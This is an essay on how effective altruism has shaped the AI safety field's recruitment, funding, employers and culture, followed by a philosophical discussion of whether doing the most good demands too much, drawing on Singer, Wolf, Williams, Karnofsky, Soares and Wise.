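Some critics think a newcomer like Ruth is still under the movement's influence. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, Ahmed (2023) writes that a growing number of people in AI safety have no affiliation with effective altruism, longtermism or the study of existential risk. But she argues that they must still pass through institutions shaped by those communities, and so absorb their ideas about what counts as knowledge. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a journal article, finds this shared culture in online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize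 competitions.

This is convincing for people who come in through fellowships, since the movement's donors fund many of them and its members started several. But "must" is too strong for the field as a whole. A doctoral student can start working on AI safety because her supervisor does, and a company can move an engineer to its safety team. Neither needs a forum, course or fellowship connected with the movement. How often this happens is one of the main gaps in the surveys, because they rarely reach such people.

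### Effective altruism's share today

In 2022 people from effective altruism and neighbouring communities probably made up most of the AI safety field. Around that time Ahmed heard Sam Bowman, a New York University computer scientist on leave at Anthropic, say that most advocates of AI safety belonged to communities built around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism. This fits Bergal's impression, though Bowman was including people interested in existential risk who had little to do with effective altruism.

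If McAleese's two estimates are comparable, the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, from about 400 people to 1,100. About 700 of them would then be newcomers, or somewhat fewer if his 2022 list missed some organisations. The surveys of what influenced people to join the field mostly cover those who were already in it in 2022.

As an illustration, if effective altruism brought in 70 per cent of those 400 people and 30 per cent of the 700 newcomers, it would account for 490 people (280 plus 210), or about 45 per cent of the field's 1,100. Its share would be 57 per cent if it brought in half of the newcomers, and 35 per cent if it brought in only 15 per cent of them. A broader definition of the field would lower all these figures. If that definition gave a total of 2,500 people and the extra 1,400 had no link with the movement, the 490 would be only about 20 per cent.

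It is therefore reasonable to guess that a third to a half of the people on McAleese's list came to AI safety through effective altruism, but the evidence can't rule out a figure well outside that range. The share who still call themselves effective altruists is presumably lower, and the share who work in the field because of the movement is lower still, since some would have come anyway.

The share of the field that came through effective altruism is probably falling, because much of the growth is at institutions that people don't usually join through the movement. About 135 of the people McAleese lists work for the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, none of which existed before 2023. He also suspects that AI safety has grown faster in universities than in new effective altruist organisations. If he is right, the people missing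 from his list disproportionately have no tie to the movement, and its real share is lower than the list suggests.

The companies are making the field harder to define. Mint reports that Anthropic objected to the estimate of 119 safety staff partly because safety is built into all its key teams. An engineer there might spend part of the week on safety without having chosen it as a career. The size of the field, and so effective altruism's share of it, depends heavily on whether such people are counted.

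But new employers sometimes hire people who entered the field by existing routes. GovAI's fellows go on to the AI Security Institute, and Wu reached OpenAI through a student group and a bootcamp. Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, CEA and 80,000 Hours. A future survey could therefore easily find that fewer AI safety workers have any connection with effective altruism, while just as many say that something the movement's largest funder paid for changed their careers.

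80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the rise of powerful language models, which made far more people interested in AI of every kind, but doubts that AI safety would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. This is hard to check because ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, just as spending and effort on recruitment were also increasing. A student who used ChatGPT that winter and took an AI safety course the next spring may not know which of the two changed her mind.

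## Where these people go to work, and the disputes about it

On the narrowest count, AI companies employ about a tenth of the people who work full-time on AI safety. The table sorts McAleese's 2025 list by type of employer, leaving out groups that had closed and one duplicate entry.

| Employer | Full-time workers | Share | Largest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent technical groups, startups and training programmes | 340 | 31% | Apart Research, METR, Goodfire |
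| Policy, advocacy and strategy groups | 330 | 30% | GovAI, Pause AI |
| Universities | 185 | 17% | Research centres at Cambridge, Georgetown and Stanford |
| Government bodies | 135 | 12% | UK AI Security Institute, European AI Office |
| AI companies | 110 | 10% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |

The companies' share is the least certain. Glass.ai's higher estimate of their safety staff would raise it to more than a quarter.

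Pay and computing power draw people to the companies. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the average doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far more than a university can afford. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. But some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

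In return, staff give up some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before release. The employee said that most of their comments were about how a paper would come across, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared.

Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research offer more freedom and can work quickly. They depend mostly on donors, because US federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research. Government jobs can require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and often require a move to Washington or Brussels, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what the field has published about hiring.

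### Working for an AI company

Effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers of AI should control its development, according to an Economist leader published in Hindustan Times. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a database of 323 events in the field's history, records that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017. That was most of the $43.2 million it spent on technical safety that year. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, has also invested in Anthropic. 80,000 Hours has sent people to the two companies. Ahmed, who studies the field's culture, said in Overthink's *Episode 101* that its job board listed posts at both as ways to prevent an AI catastrophe.

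Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he isn't part of the movement, despite his student pledge. That may well be true, but it does little to settle the dispute, which is about how these companies have affected the pace of AI and whether people who fear the technology should work for them.

The Economist thinks the founders' plan partly backfired. By creating more labs and therefore more competition, effective altruists "have probably accelerated AI's progress". The editorial doesn't estimate by how much, which would be hard to do. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT the next year. Training such a model then took only a handful of chips, so a university lab could in theory have done it. But nobody knows how long it would have taken someone else to build one if OpenAI hadn't existed.

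Safety research can also speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method came partly out of safety research in 2017. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when it was standard practice across the industry. It made chatbots better behaved, much more useful and easier to sell.

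Founding a lab and taking a job at one have very different effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that every extra year of preparation lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. A new lab that brings advanced AI forward by two years raises the risk by two points, and must be careful enough compared with its rivals to lower the risk by more than that. An engineer who joins an existing lab might bring AI forward by a day, which adds less than 0.003 points, or not at all if the company would otherwise have hired someone just as good. The Economist could therefore be right about the founders while a safety researcher who joins today does more good than harm.

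The argument for joining an AI company is that insiders can test a model before its public release, change how the company trains it and object when a release looks unsafe. There is some evidence that companies hold back. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI scrapped plans to release its latest model after the model appeared too dangerous in testing, and Anthropic has refused to let its models be used for some military purposes despite a feud with the Trump administration. But executives made both decisions, and it isn't clear how much a junior researcher could have influenced them.

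OpenAI's Superalignment team is a discouraging example. The company announced the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years. Ten months later its two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team, whose influence had depended entirely on management's promise.

Another objection is that safety staff help the company's image even when they change nothing. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for when company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then point to their own safety research as a reason to trust them with building it quickly. The former OpenAI researcher said the bar for publication was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, an employee who finds something alarming may be unable to tell the people who most need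 to know.

People who avoid working for the AI companies can end up helping them too. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash complained that three people from one organisation that did forecasting and evaluations were now at a newly announced startup, and called it "a massive burning of the commons". Such organisations need people who understand the most advanced AI, and that knowledge is also valuable to anyone trying to build it.

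The argument for joining an AI company to influence it from inside is strongest for a safety researcher who needs access to unreleased models and whose job wouldn't otherwise go to someone equally worried. It is much weaker for an engineer who would spend several years improving the models in the hope of having a say later. By then the engineer may have a large salary, a stake in the company and mostly colleagues who think the work is fine.

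### Whether the field trains too many researchers

Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering the field. Only three were for non-researchers, and each accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. Clay had completed a selective fellowship before university, then spent six months applying for others without success.

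One of Clay's complaints is that people are selected for research ability when the jobs they end up in need other skills. Many people who now run organisations or do advocacy first had to get into a research fellowship, which typically accepts fewer than one in 20 applicants. To use illustrative figures, someone who just misses out at the 94th percentile for research might be at the 99th for government work. The complaint is reasonable, because the best researchers are unlikely to be the best at everything.

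Clay bases the case for what the field needs instead on a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who put leadership, policy expertise and media engagement among the most valuable skills to recruit for. Clay says their top seven skills all relate to management or communications. A commenter objected that strategy and knowledge of government are neither, and that plenty of effort already goes into training people for government. The survey is probably the one for the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of the movement's leaders. Zurek points out that it covered effective altruism as a whole, so it is unclear how far its results apply to AI safety.

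A year earlier, Justen, Base and Li had asked 19 AI safety experts which groups the field most needed. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Nearly all of these are technical people, and most are researchers. The experts also wanted more policymakers, especially those with technical expertise. The two surveys therefore overlap, but the earlier one gives Clay's argument much less support.

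The sharpest disagreement is about who makes a good manager. Clay imagines two applicants for a senior management post. One did MATS, became a safety researcher and then managed other researchers. The other has an MBA from a competitive business school, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thinks many employers would see the researcher as more committed to the cause, even if the business manager had given away 10 per cent of their income or started an AI safety group.

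A commenter with long experience of hiring would also choose the researcher, but for a different reason. The commenter argued that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately on the job, whereas the business manager might never understand AI well enough to judge which projects matter. Another commenter, a university mathematician, once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, and every one of them dropped out. This was only one class, and plenty of people learn technical subjects late, but it suggests why organisations promote researchers who may not be especially good at managing.

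Zurek's spring 2026 review suggests that experience is scarcer than any particular skill. Fellowships are training plenty of new researchers, but there are too few senior ones to supervise them. Employers therefore look for recruits who need little supervision, which makes it harder for newcomers to gain experience. Research managers are particularly hard to find, although they needn't be outstanding researchers.

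The problem is similar outside research. Many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. For senior operations jobs, such as running an organisation's hiring and finances as it grows, employers mostly find young people who share the mission or experienced people who don't. Only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They leave some promising projects unfunded because nobody has time to assess them.

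Policy training looks less neglected than Clay's count implies. Zurek found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy, which together probably train several hundred people a year. The two counts may differ because many of these programmes train people to do policy research, which Clay would have counted as research. Zurek found almost nothing recent and public about what policy employers want, and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

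The field may also be overlooking people who could already do these jobs. Zurek wrote that there are hardly any pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, and two readers objected. One pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with about four million members and 130 years of practice, and to the labour, civil rights and religious movements. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard from several experienced people that the field found them "too rigid and rule-bound". A reader of Ford's Transformer article criticised how the field communicates, writing that it publishes raw technical papers and relies on abstract calculations about billions of future lives, with few human stories.

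Clay is therefore right that the field lacks managers and experienced generalists, but swapping research fellowships for management ones wouldn't solve much, because a three-month programme can't give a 22-year-old ten years of management experience. Programmes for mid-career people would help more, provided employers were willing to hire people who had gained that experience at a hospital or a trade union.

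### A small circle of funders and friends

Academics were suspicious of AI safety for years. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the feeling to meeting "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Many students now want to work in the field, and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. But much of the field's training, funding and publishing still happens outside universities, and Transformer argues that its ideas have received too little scrutiny as a result.

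The ties are personal as well as financial. METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and his wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith. Even so, someone with such ties may find it awkward to criticise a friend's company or a spouse's grants.

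LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, serve some of the functions that journals serve in other fields. A job in alignment isn't enough to join the Alignment Forum; a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was "We don't know how to write ML papers." Another was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

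Critics say this leads researchers to crowd into a few subjects. Their main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by tracing what its internal parts do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and a colleague, Sarah Wiegreffe, gave practical reasons for its appeal to academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods.

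The data only partly support Hendrycks. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that interpretability received only about $1 million in itemised grants and attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as that funding would predict. Grants for the subject therefore can't explain its popularity. Anthropic's influence might, because itemised grants don't include a company's spending on its own researchers or general funding for a group that happens to work on interpretability.

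The most detailed account of the field's culture is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Ahmed wrote with Princeton colleagues Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. To learn how the community keeps itself going, they first looked at Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to see who did AI safety work, then at the community's own writing, advice and competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the group also studied how alignment researchers work.

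"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" concludes that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other in such a group. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is close might persuade a student to seek career advice. The adviser might then send her to a forum whose members make the next forecast, and she could get there without meeting anyone who doubts the first one.

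The study convincingly describes how the community works, but it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because it deliberately left other groups concerned about AI's harms largely aside and so has no comparison. It also started from the grants made by Bankman-Fried's fund, which supported effective altruist causes, so it was bound to find a lot of effective altruists. Ahmed told Overthink that most people she had interviewed were "very earnest", and that some of them didn't identify with effective altruism or believe in longtermism.

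Ahmed is more worried about the community's influence on everyone else. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says its ideas reach the public through journalists whom philanthropists pay to place in major newsrooms. She also estimates that about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety, which may lead readers to mistake a minority view for the consensus. Coefficient Giving does have wide reach as a funder, but it has also paid for criticism of itself, since it provides most of the funding for Transformer, which published the complaints about insularity.

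Defenders of the field's habits say peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers leave the job to ChatGPT. A forum post can get detailed criticism within days. But most of the critics share the writer's assumptions, so they are better at catching a mistake in an argument than at asking whether the problem is worth working on.

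AI safety's funding sources have become more varied. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with $159 million from the UK's institute alone, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. It records 24 new organisations in 2024, the most of any year, though it covers recent events in more detail than older ones. A researcher with an unfashionable idea may still have few possible funders. Zurek estimates that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some kinds of project.

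How insular the field looks also depends on who counts as part of it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argue that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk. On that definition, an academic who tests hiring software for racial bias works in AI safety, even if she has never heard of LessWrong or applied for a grant from Coefficient Giving.

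The expert survey by Justen and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether effective altruism makes AI safety work better or worse. Fourteen people answered that question, and most thought engaging with the movement generally improved a person's work. They credited it with teaching people to reason well, take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. Some also thought it could steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work, or harm them by association with something that looks like a cult.

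Justen and his co-authors warned readers not to make too much of this, because they had surveyed experts whom experienced CEA staff knew well, and CEA is less likely to know people who think the movement makes AI safety work worse. The question also doesn't cover part of the complaint about insularity, because engaging with effective altruism could make each researcher more careful while leaving them all with the same blind spot.

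Most respondents agreed that organisations with an effective altruist brand should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. The statement that governance specialists agreed with most strongly was that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism.

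## Does doing the most good demand too much?

The demandingness objection is that a moral view must be wrong if it requires too much sacrifice. Effective altruists often reply that their project doesn't require any particular sacrifice. But the movement grew partly out of an argument that implies people should sacrifice a great deal, and anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to feel bad about almost any free evening.

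### Singer's argument

The argument is the one in Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine, and it has four steps:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. People who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering, and most of what they would give up to do it matters far less.
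4. So they ought to prevent it, and they act wrongly if they don't.

Hardly anyone denies that starvation is bad or that donations can save lives, so most of the dispute is about step 2. If that principle is right, much of what people call charity is a duty. Most people consider donating supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Singer holds that someone whose old clothes are still warm acts wrongly if she buys new ones to look well dressed when the money could have kept another person from starving.

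Singer gives a strong and a weaker version of the principle. The strong version, in step 2, allows people to stop giving only when a further gift would require a sacrifice comparable to the harm it prevents. The weaker version allows them to stop as soon as a gift would require sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version and offered the weaker one only to show that even it would require a great change in how people live.

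The strong principle can require a donor to give away nearly all her income. Suppose she earns 20 times as much as the people she helps, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A dollar then does 20 times as much good for them as for her. When she has given away half her income, she still has ten times as much as they do, so she has to continue. At 90 per cent, a dollar still does twice as much good for them. She can stop at 95 per cent, when she is as poor as they are. Singer accepts this result, writing that such a donor would end up in nearly the same material circumstances as a Bengali refugee.

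The weaker principle sounds much gentler, but it also has no obvious stopping point, because it applies again after every gift. Someone who skips a $5 coffee to donate the money faces the same choice the next morning. No single coffee is morally significant, yet a year of them costs $1,825, and a life without any small pleasures may be a significant loss. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge these sacrifices one at a time or together. She may go on giving for a very long time if she judges them one at a time, while judging them together requires her to decide for herself how much is enough.

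The weaker principle also leaves her to decide what counts as morally significant. In a postscript, Singer conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that someone could think being fashionably dressed was morally significant without being obviously irrational, which makes the duty too easy to avoid. The principle can therefore demand nearly everything or rather little, depending on who applies it. Conscientious people tend to distrust their own excuses, so they will probably take it to demand a great deal.

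Some philosophers worried that under a code this strict, people told to give away everything they don't need might stop obeying moral rules altogether. Singer thought this unlikely. He argued that people's idea of what is reasonable depends heavily on those around them, so giving away half one's income sounds absurd only where 5 per cent counts as generous. He added that the worry affects only what we should require of others, not what we ourselves ought to do. An effective altruist could therefore tell newcomers that 10 per cent is plenty while privately believing that she owes far more.

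Singer does not mention guilt in any of the four steps. He comes close to saying people should feel guilty when he remarks that they feel no guilt about buying a new car instead of giving to famine relief, and calls their way of looking at the matter unjustified. But the claim that people who act wrongly should feel guilty is separate from his argument, and even some philosophers who share his demanding view of morality reject it.

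### When the resource is a career

Giving What We Can's 10 per cent is a minimum, but it also gives donors a recognised point at which they can stop. Careers have no such figure. Ten per cent of an 80,000-hour career would be 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, but the movement has no custom of working on an important problem for four years and then doing something else.

Singer saw in 1972 that his argument covered work as well as money. He wrote that, given the state of the world, people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering. Someone who takes this literally has to ask whether she should work at weekends, can spare the time to have children, and may stay in a field she loves.

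A career is also harder to divide than an income. A donor can give away a tenth of her salary and spend the rest as she likes. A musician who gives a tenth of her working week to AI safety spends half a day on it, which isn't enough to become much of a researcher. If she wants to contribute through research, she will probably have to give up music as a profession.

Large estimates of impact make the demand heavier. In the earlier invented example, one extra AI safety worker saves 8,000 lives in expectation over an 80,000-hour career. That is one life for every ten hours of work, so taking an eight-hour Saturday off would mean 0.8 fewer lives saved in expectation. With the example's lower figure of eight lives, saving each one would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of work. How much the Saturday matters morally therefore depends on a guess about impact. The calculation also treats every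 hour as equally productive, which is wrong if the worker is exhausted.

### Wolf and the unattractive saint

In *Moral Saints*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) considers a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. She is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. Someone who spends all her time raising money for Oxfam isn't reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving her backhand, and Wolf thinks a life without any such pursuits is "strangely barren".

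She describes two such people. The Loving Saint gives up everything else gladly, because other people's happiness makes her happy. The Rational Saint still wants a normal life but denies it to herself out of duty. Wolf suspects that the Loving Saint cannot see some of what the world has to offer, and that the Rational Saint may suffer from extreme self-hatred. An effective altruist who works out of guilt resembles the Rational Saint.

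Other ambitions can take over a life too. But Wolf thinks an aspiring Olympic swimmer chooses swimming over other things she wants, whereas someone who wants to be as moral as possible feels she has no choice. The objection applies mainly to an AI safety researcher who works sixty hours a week because she thinks she has no right to do anything else, rather than to one who works the same hours because she finds the problem fascinating.

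Wolf denies that it is always better to be morally better, but she doesn't conclude that moral theories are too demanding. She accepts that a saint would be morally better than the rest of us. But people can also judge a life by whether it is a good one to live, and by that standard musical skill and a sense of humour matter a great deal. Someone can therefore admit that she could do more good and still not think she has to apologise for the rest of her life.

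An obvious objection is that playing the oboe is a poor reason to let a child die. Wolf partly agrees. She says the happiness a well-rounded life adds is tiny compared with what full-time work for the sick and starving could achieve. She also declines to give a rule for balancing morality against everything else, because she doubts that a satisfying one exists. People who accept her argument may do less than the most good they can, but they get little help in deciding how much to do.

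In *Saints*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1984) objected to Wolf's portrait, arguing that real saints have been intensely interesting people with joys that only saints can know. The criticism is fair, but it won't comfort someone who is trying to be a saint and is miserable.

### Williams and the chemist

In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams illustrates his objection to utilitarianism with George, a newly qualified chemist with small children who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a man with no such scruples will take the job and probably advance the research faster.

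Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, implies that George should take the job. The idea of counterfactual impact relies on the same reasoning. Someone who fears advanced AI and has an offer from an AI company faces a similar choice.

Williams thinks this answer is wrong for George. He sees George's opposition to these weapons as a commitment, something George may have built his life around. In the calculation, it is one satisfaction among many, to be dropped whenever other people's plans change the result. If George accepts that, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense.

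The demand is so large because of what Williams calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. A researcher who takes a year off is then responsible for any harm she would have prevented in that year, including harm that someone else causes.

His objection works best for people whom career advice would pull away from work they love. It is much weaker for someone whose deepest commitment is to preventing an AI catastrophe, because that work is already her own project. Williams also doesn't claim that integrity always comes first. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting one himself, when soldiers would otherwise kill all 20. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. People who believe AI could kill everyone will say their situation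 is more like Jim's than George's, and Williams's argument doesn't show that they're wrong.

### Karnofsky on the danger of maximising

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky raises a problem that remains even if people owe the world everything they have. He argues that maximising one thing means setting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone who isn't sure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists aren't sure what the right thing is. Some think the more people live in the distant future, the better, while others think nearly the opposite.

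Karnofsky expects that someone who based all her actions on calculating what would do the most good would be at high risk of becoming a bad friend, a bad partner and a narrow thinker. She might refuse to help a friend in trouble because her work seemed more valuable, then discover years later that she had misjudged its value.

He thought most effective altruists avoided this because they were reasonable people who didn't take the idea to its limit. He said they typically take a job with an unusually valuable mission, give away an unusual amount, perhaps eat less meat, and otherwise live much as they would have. But he was nervous about circles where people seemed to "show off" how self-sacrificing they were. After FTX collapsed a couple of months later, he said he would now write a less reassuring account of how well the movement avoids these dangers.

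One commenter thought that most of the pressure on effective altruists was toward moderation, because they want to be liked, to have ordinary family lives, and to avoid embarrassing the movement by being weird. The commenter also admitted that the movement attracts people who follow arguments wherever they lead. Both could be true, since a movement of mostly moderate people can still include some who take its ideas to extremes.

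### "Only with whatever you choose to give"

The usual reply to this objection is that the movement's definition sets no level of sacrifice. MacAskill's *Effective Altruism: Introduction* (2017) compares effective altruism with science, which is also a project rather than a set of claims. On this view, someone who donates 1 per cent of her income to an excellent charity is practising effective altruism on a small scale and isn't breaking any rule.

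The definition does leave out how much to give, but that doesn't mean a small amount is enough. The definition therefore gives no relief to someone who already believes Singer's argument.

When applied to careers, it also has the odd effect of setting the most demanding standard for the people who have already offered the most. For a nurse who wants to devote her career to doing good, "whatever you choose to give" can mean an entire working life, and she falls short if she could do more in another field, while a man who wants only a comfortable life can spend 40 years in a pointless job without falling short, because he never set out to do good.

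The forum post *Clarifying the core of effective altruism* argues that movements can also fail by demanding too little of people to give them a strong sense of purpose, especially those who aren't naturally very altruistic. It suggests that effective altruism's leaders may have poor intuitions about such people.

### Opportunity instead of duty

MacAskill often presents the chance to help others as good news. In his conversation with Mounk, he said that people in rich countries have an "enormous opportunity" to improve other people's lives. Someone who rescued a child from a lake would feel like a hero, and many people could do as much every year by donating.

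This framing is kinder and probably more persuasive. But in the same answer MacAskill told Mounk that making the world better "should be part of your motivation", and that he would ask anyone who lacked this motivation why. That is close to saying people ought to help. Mounk responded by bringing up the moral obligation that Singer argues for.

It makes a difference to call doing the most good an opportunity, because nobody does wrong merely by passing up an opportunity. But passing up a chance to save a child is different from passing up a chance to see Venice. Someone who does so may still think about the child, even if she calls it an opportunity.

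### Rest that has to earn its place

The most practical reply, which Singer accepts, is that people who wear themselves out through overwork get less done. The philosopher Kurt Baier had objected that utilitarianism would never let anyone relax. J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism in the first half of his book with Williams, replied that a day off might triple someone's capacity for good works the next day. He also suggested that we should perhaps relax much less than we do.

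Suppose a researcher's output per hour falls steadily as her week gets longer. The figures are invented.

| Hours worked per week | Output per hour | Output per week |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 24 |
| 70 | 0.3 | 21 |

If a researcher should work the hours that maximise her output, then she should cut back from 70 hours a week to 50, which would raise her output by 19 per cent. But if she works 40 hours, she should work ten more for a gain of 4 per cent. She may want those ten hours for her children or her garden, but by this reasoning they would be wasted because they don't make her more productive.

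Wolf saw this problem decades before the movement existed. She accepts that a utilitarian might achieve more by allowing herself "carefully monitored" time for a hobby. But the utilitarian would have to be willing to give the hobby up as soon as it stopped serving the general good, and Wolf thinks only a weak and rather peculiar passion could survive that condition. A researcher who plays the cello so that she will be fresh on Monday has to keep checking whether it is working, and if she comes back tired, she has failed at resting too.

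Smart would add, rightly, that the pleasure of playing counts for something in itself, but one person's pleasure is very little beside the lives she thinks she could save. The productivity argument is a good reason not to overwork, but it can't reassure someone who feels that every free hour needs a justification, because it rests on the same assumption.

### Soares's alternative to guilt

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, wrote a long series of blog posts about these feelings. The series later became a book, Soares's *Replacing Guilt* (2020), and a nearly six-hour audiobook, Truda and Soares's *Replacing Guilt* (2021). One of the book's five parts is called "Drop your obligations".

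In *Don't steer with guilt*, Soares describes guilt as a threat, a tool that "works by not occurring". A student expects to feel guilty if she misses a deadline. If the threat works, she starts on time and never feels the guilt. But a student who feels guilty every week is suffering the punishment without changing her behaviour.

In *Replacing guilt*, Soares calls motivating oneself with guilt "both unhealthy and inefficient", but says it is common, especially among effective altruists. His opening essay describes people who watch television for hours, feel terrible and work furiously the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop before they are exhausted, so they keep wearing themselves out.

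Soares distinguishes two forms of guilt. Listless guilt is a vague sense that there must be more to life than video games and parties, while specific guilt is about a particular failing, such as a wasted afternoon. In *You're allowed to fight for something*, he writes that many of his friends are effective altruists who suffer from specific guilt, which tends to be as bad as the listless kind or worse. He was describing his own circle, so this doesn't show how common guilt is in the movement.

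Soares says most people can't get rid of listless guilt by willpower. He advises them to explore the feeling until they either find something worth working towards or discover that nothing is missing. His *Caring about something larger than yourself* describes the first steps as believing that one can care about something and then finding it.

For specific guilt, he suggests making the complaint precise. "I should have worked harder" might become "I should have finished that code review on Tuesday evening instead of watching a film." The person can then ask whether she wanted to do the review or only felt that she was supposed to, and whether anyone as tired as she was could have done it. She may find something to change, such as doing reviews in the morning, and once she has learned that, more guilt would add nothing.

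Caring about how things turn out replaces guilt. In *Dark, Not Colorless*, Soares advises people facing problems larger than themselves to accept that they may lose, give up dreams of total victory and draw motivation from how bad things are. He also rejects the common idea that rest comes after people finish their obligations. The obligations never end, so he recommends finding a pace of work that feels sustainable and treating it as normal.

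Soares's approach is better than telling people to rest so that they can work more, because someone who discovers that she never wanted an AI career can drop the obligation. But he doesn't lower the standard for those who do care. *Replacing Guilt* ends by advising readers to take whichever available action seems most likely to lead to "a future full of light". Readers who follow that advice literally must still weigh an evening with friends against everything else they could be doing. Someone who learns that guilt is inefficient may also start to feel guilty about feeling guilty.

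### Wise on setting limits

Julia Wise, for years the Centre for Effective Altruism's community liaison, does limit the standard. She advises people to decide in advance how much they will give and to treat the rest of their money as theirs to spend, without comparing each purchase with what a charity could do with it. She also points out that people have more than one goal. A donation to a friend's fundraiser is part of being a good friend, and needn't be weighed against buying malaria nets. The same approach could work for time, if someone sets her working hours and stops asking each evening whether she ought to do more.

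Singer's weaker principle was hard to stop applying because each day's coffee raised the question again. She avoids this by making the decision once instead of every morning.

A strict maximiser will find it hard to keep to such a limit. Rules of thumb save people the trouble of weighing every case, but as Williams explains, a utilitarian has no reason left to follow one once she notices that breaking it would do more good. Wise's advice will therefore work best for people who agree with Wolf that the rest of their lives has value of its own. Any limit they set will be somewhat arbitrary, but the 10 per cent figure is arbitrary too.

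### What follows from which principle

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several different claims as a single one called effective altruism.

| Conclusion | What someone must accept to reach it |
|---|---|
| Money set aside for doing good should go where it does the most good | The movement's definition of itself |
| Someone who wants her career to do the most good should compare fields by impact and fit | The definition, plus estimates of how pressing each problem is |
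| Well-off people who give nothing act wrongly | Singer's weaker principle |
| People should give and work until more sacrifice would cost them about as much as it helps others | Singer's strong principle |
| People should rest only as much as makes them more productive | The strong principle, plus the view that their own enjoyment weighs almost nothing beside the lives at stake |
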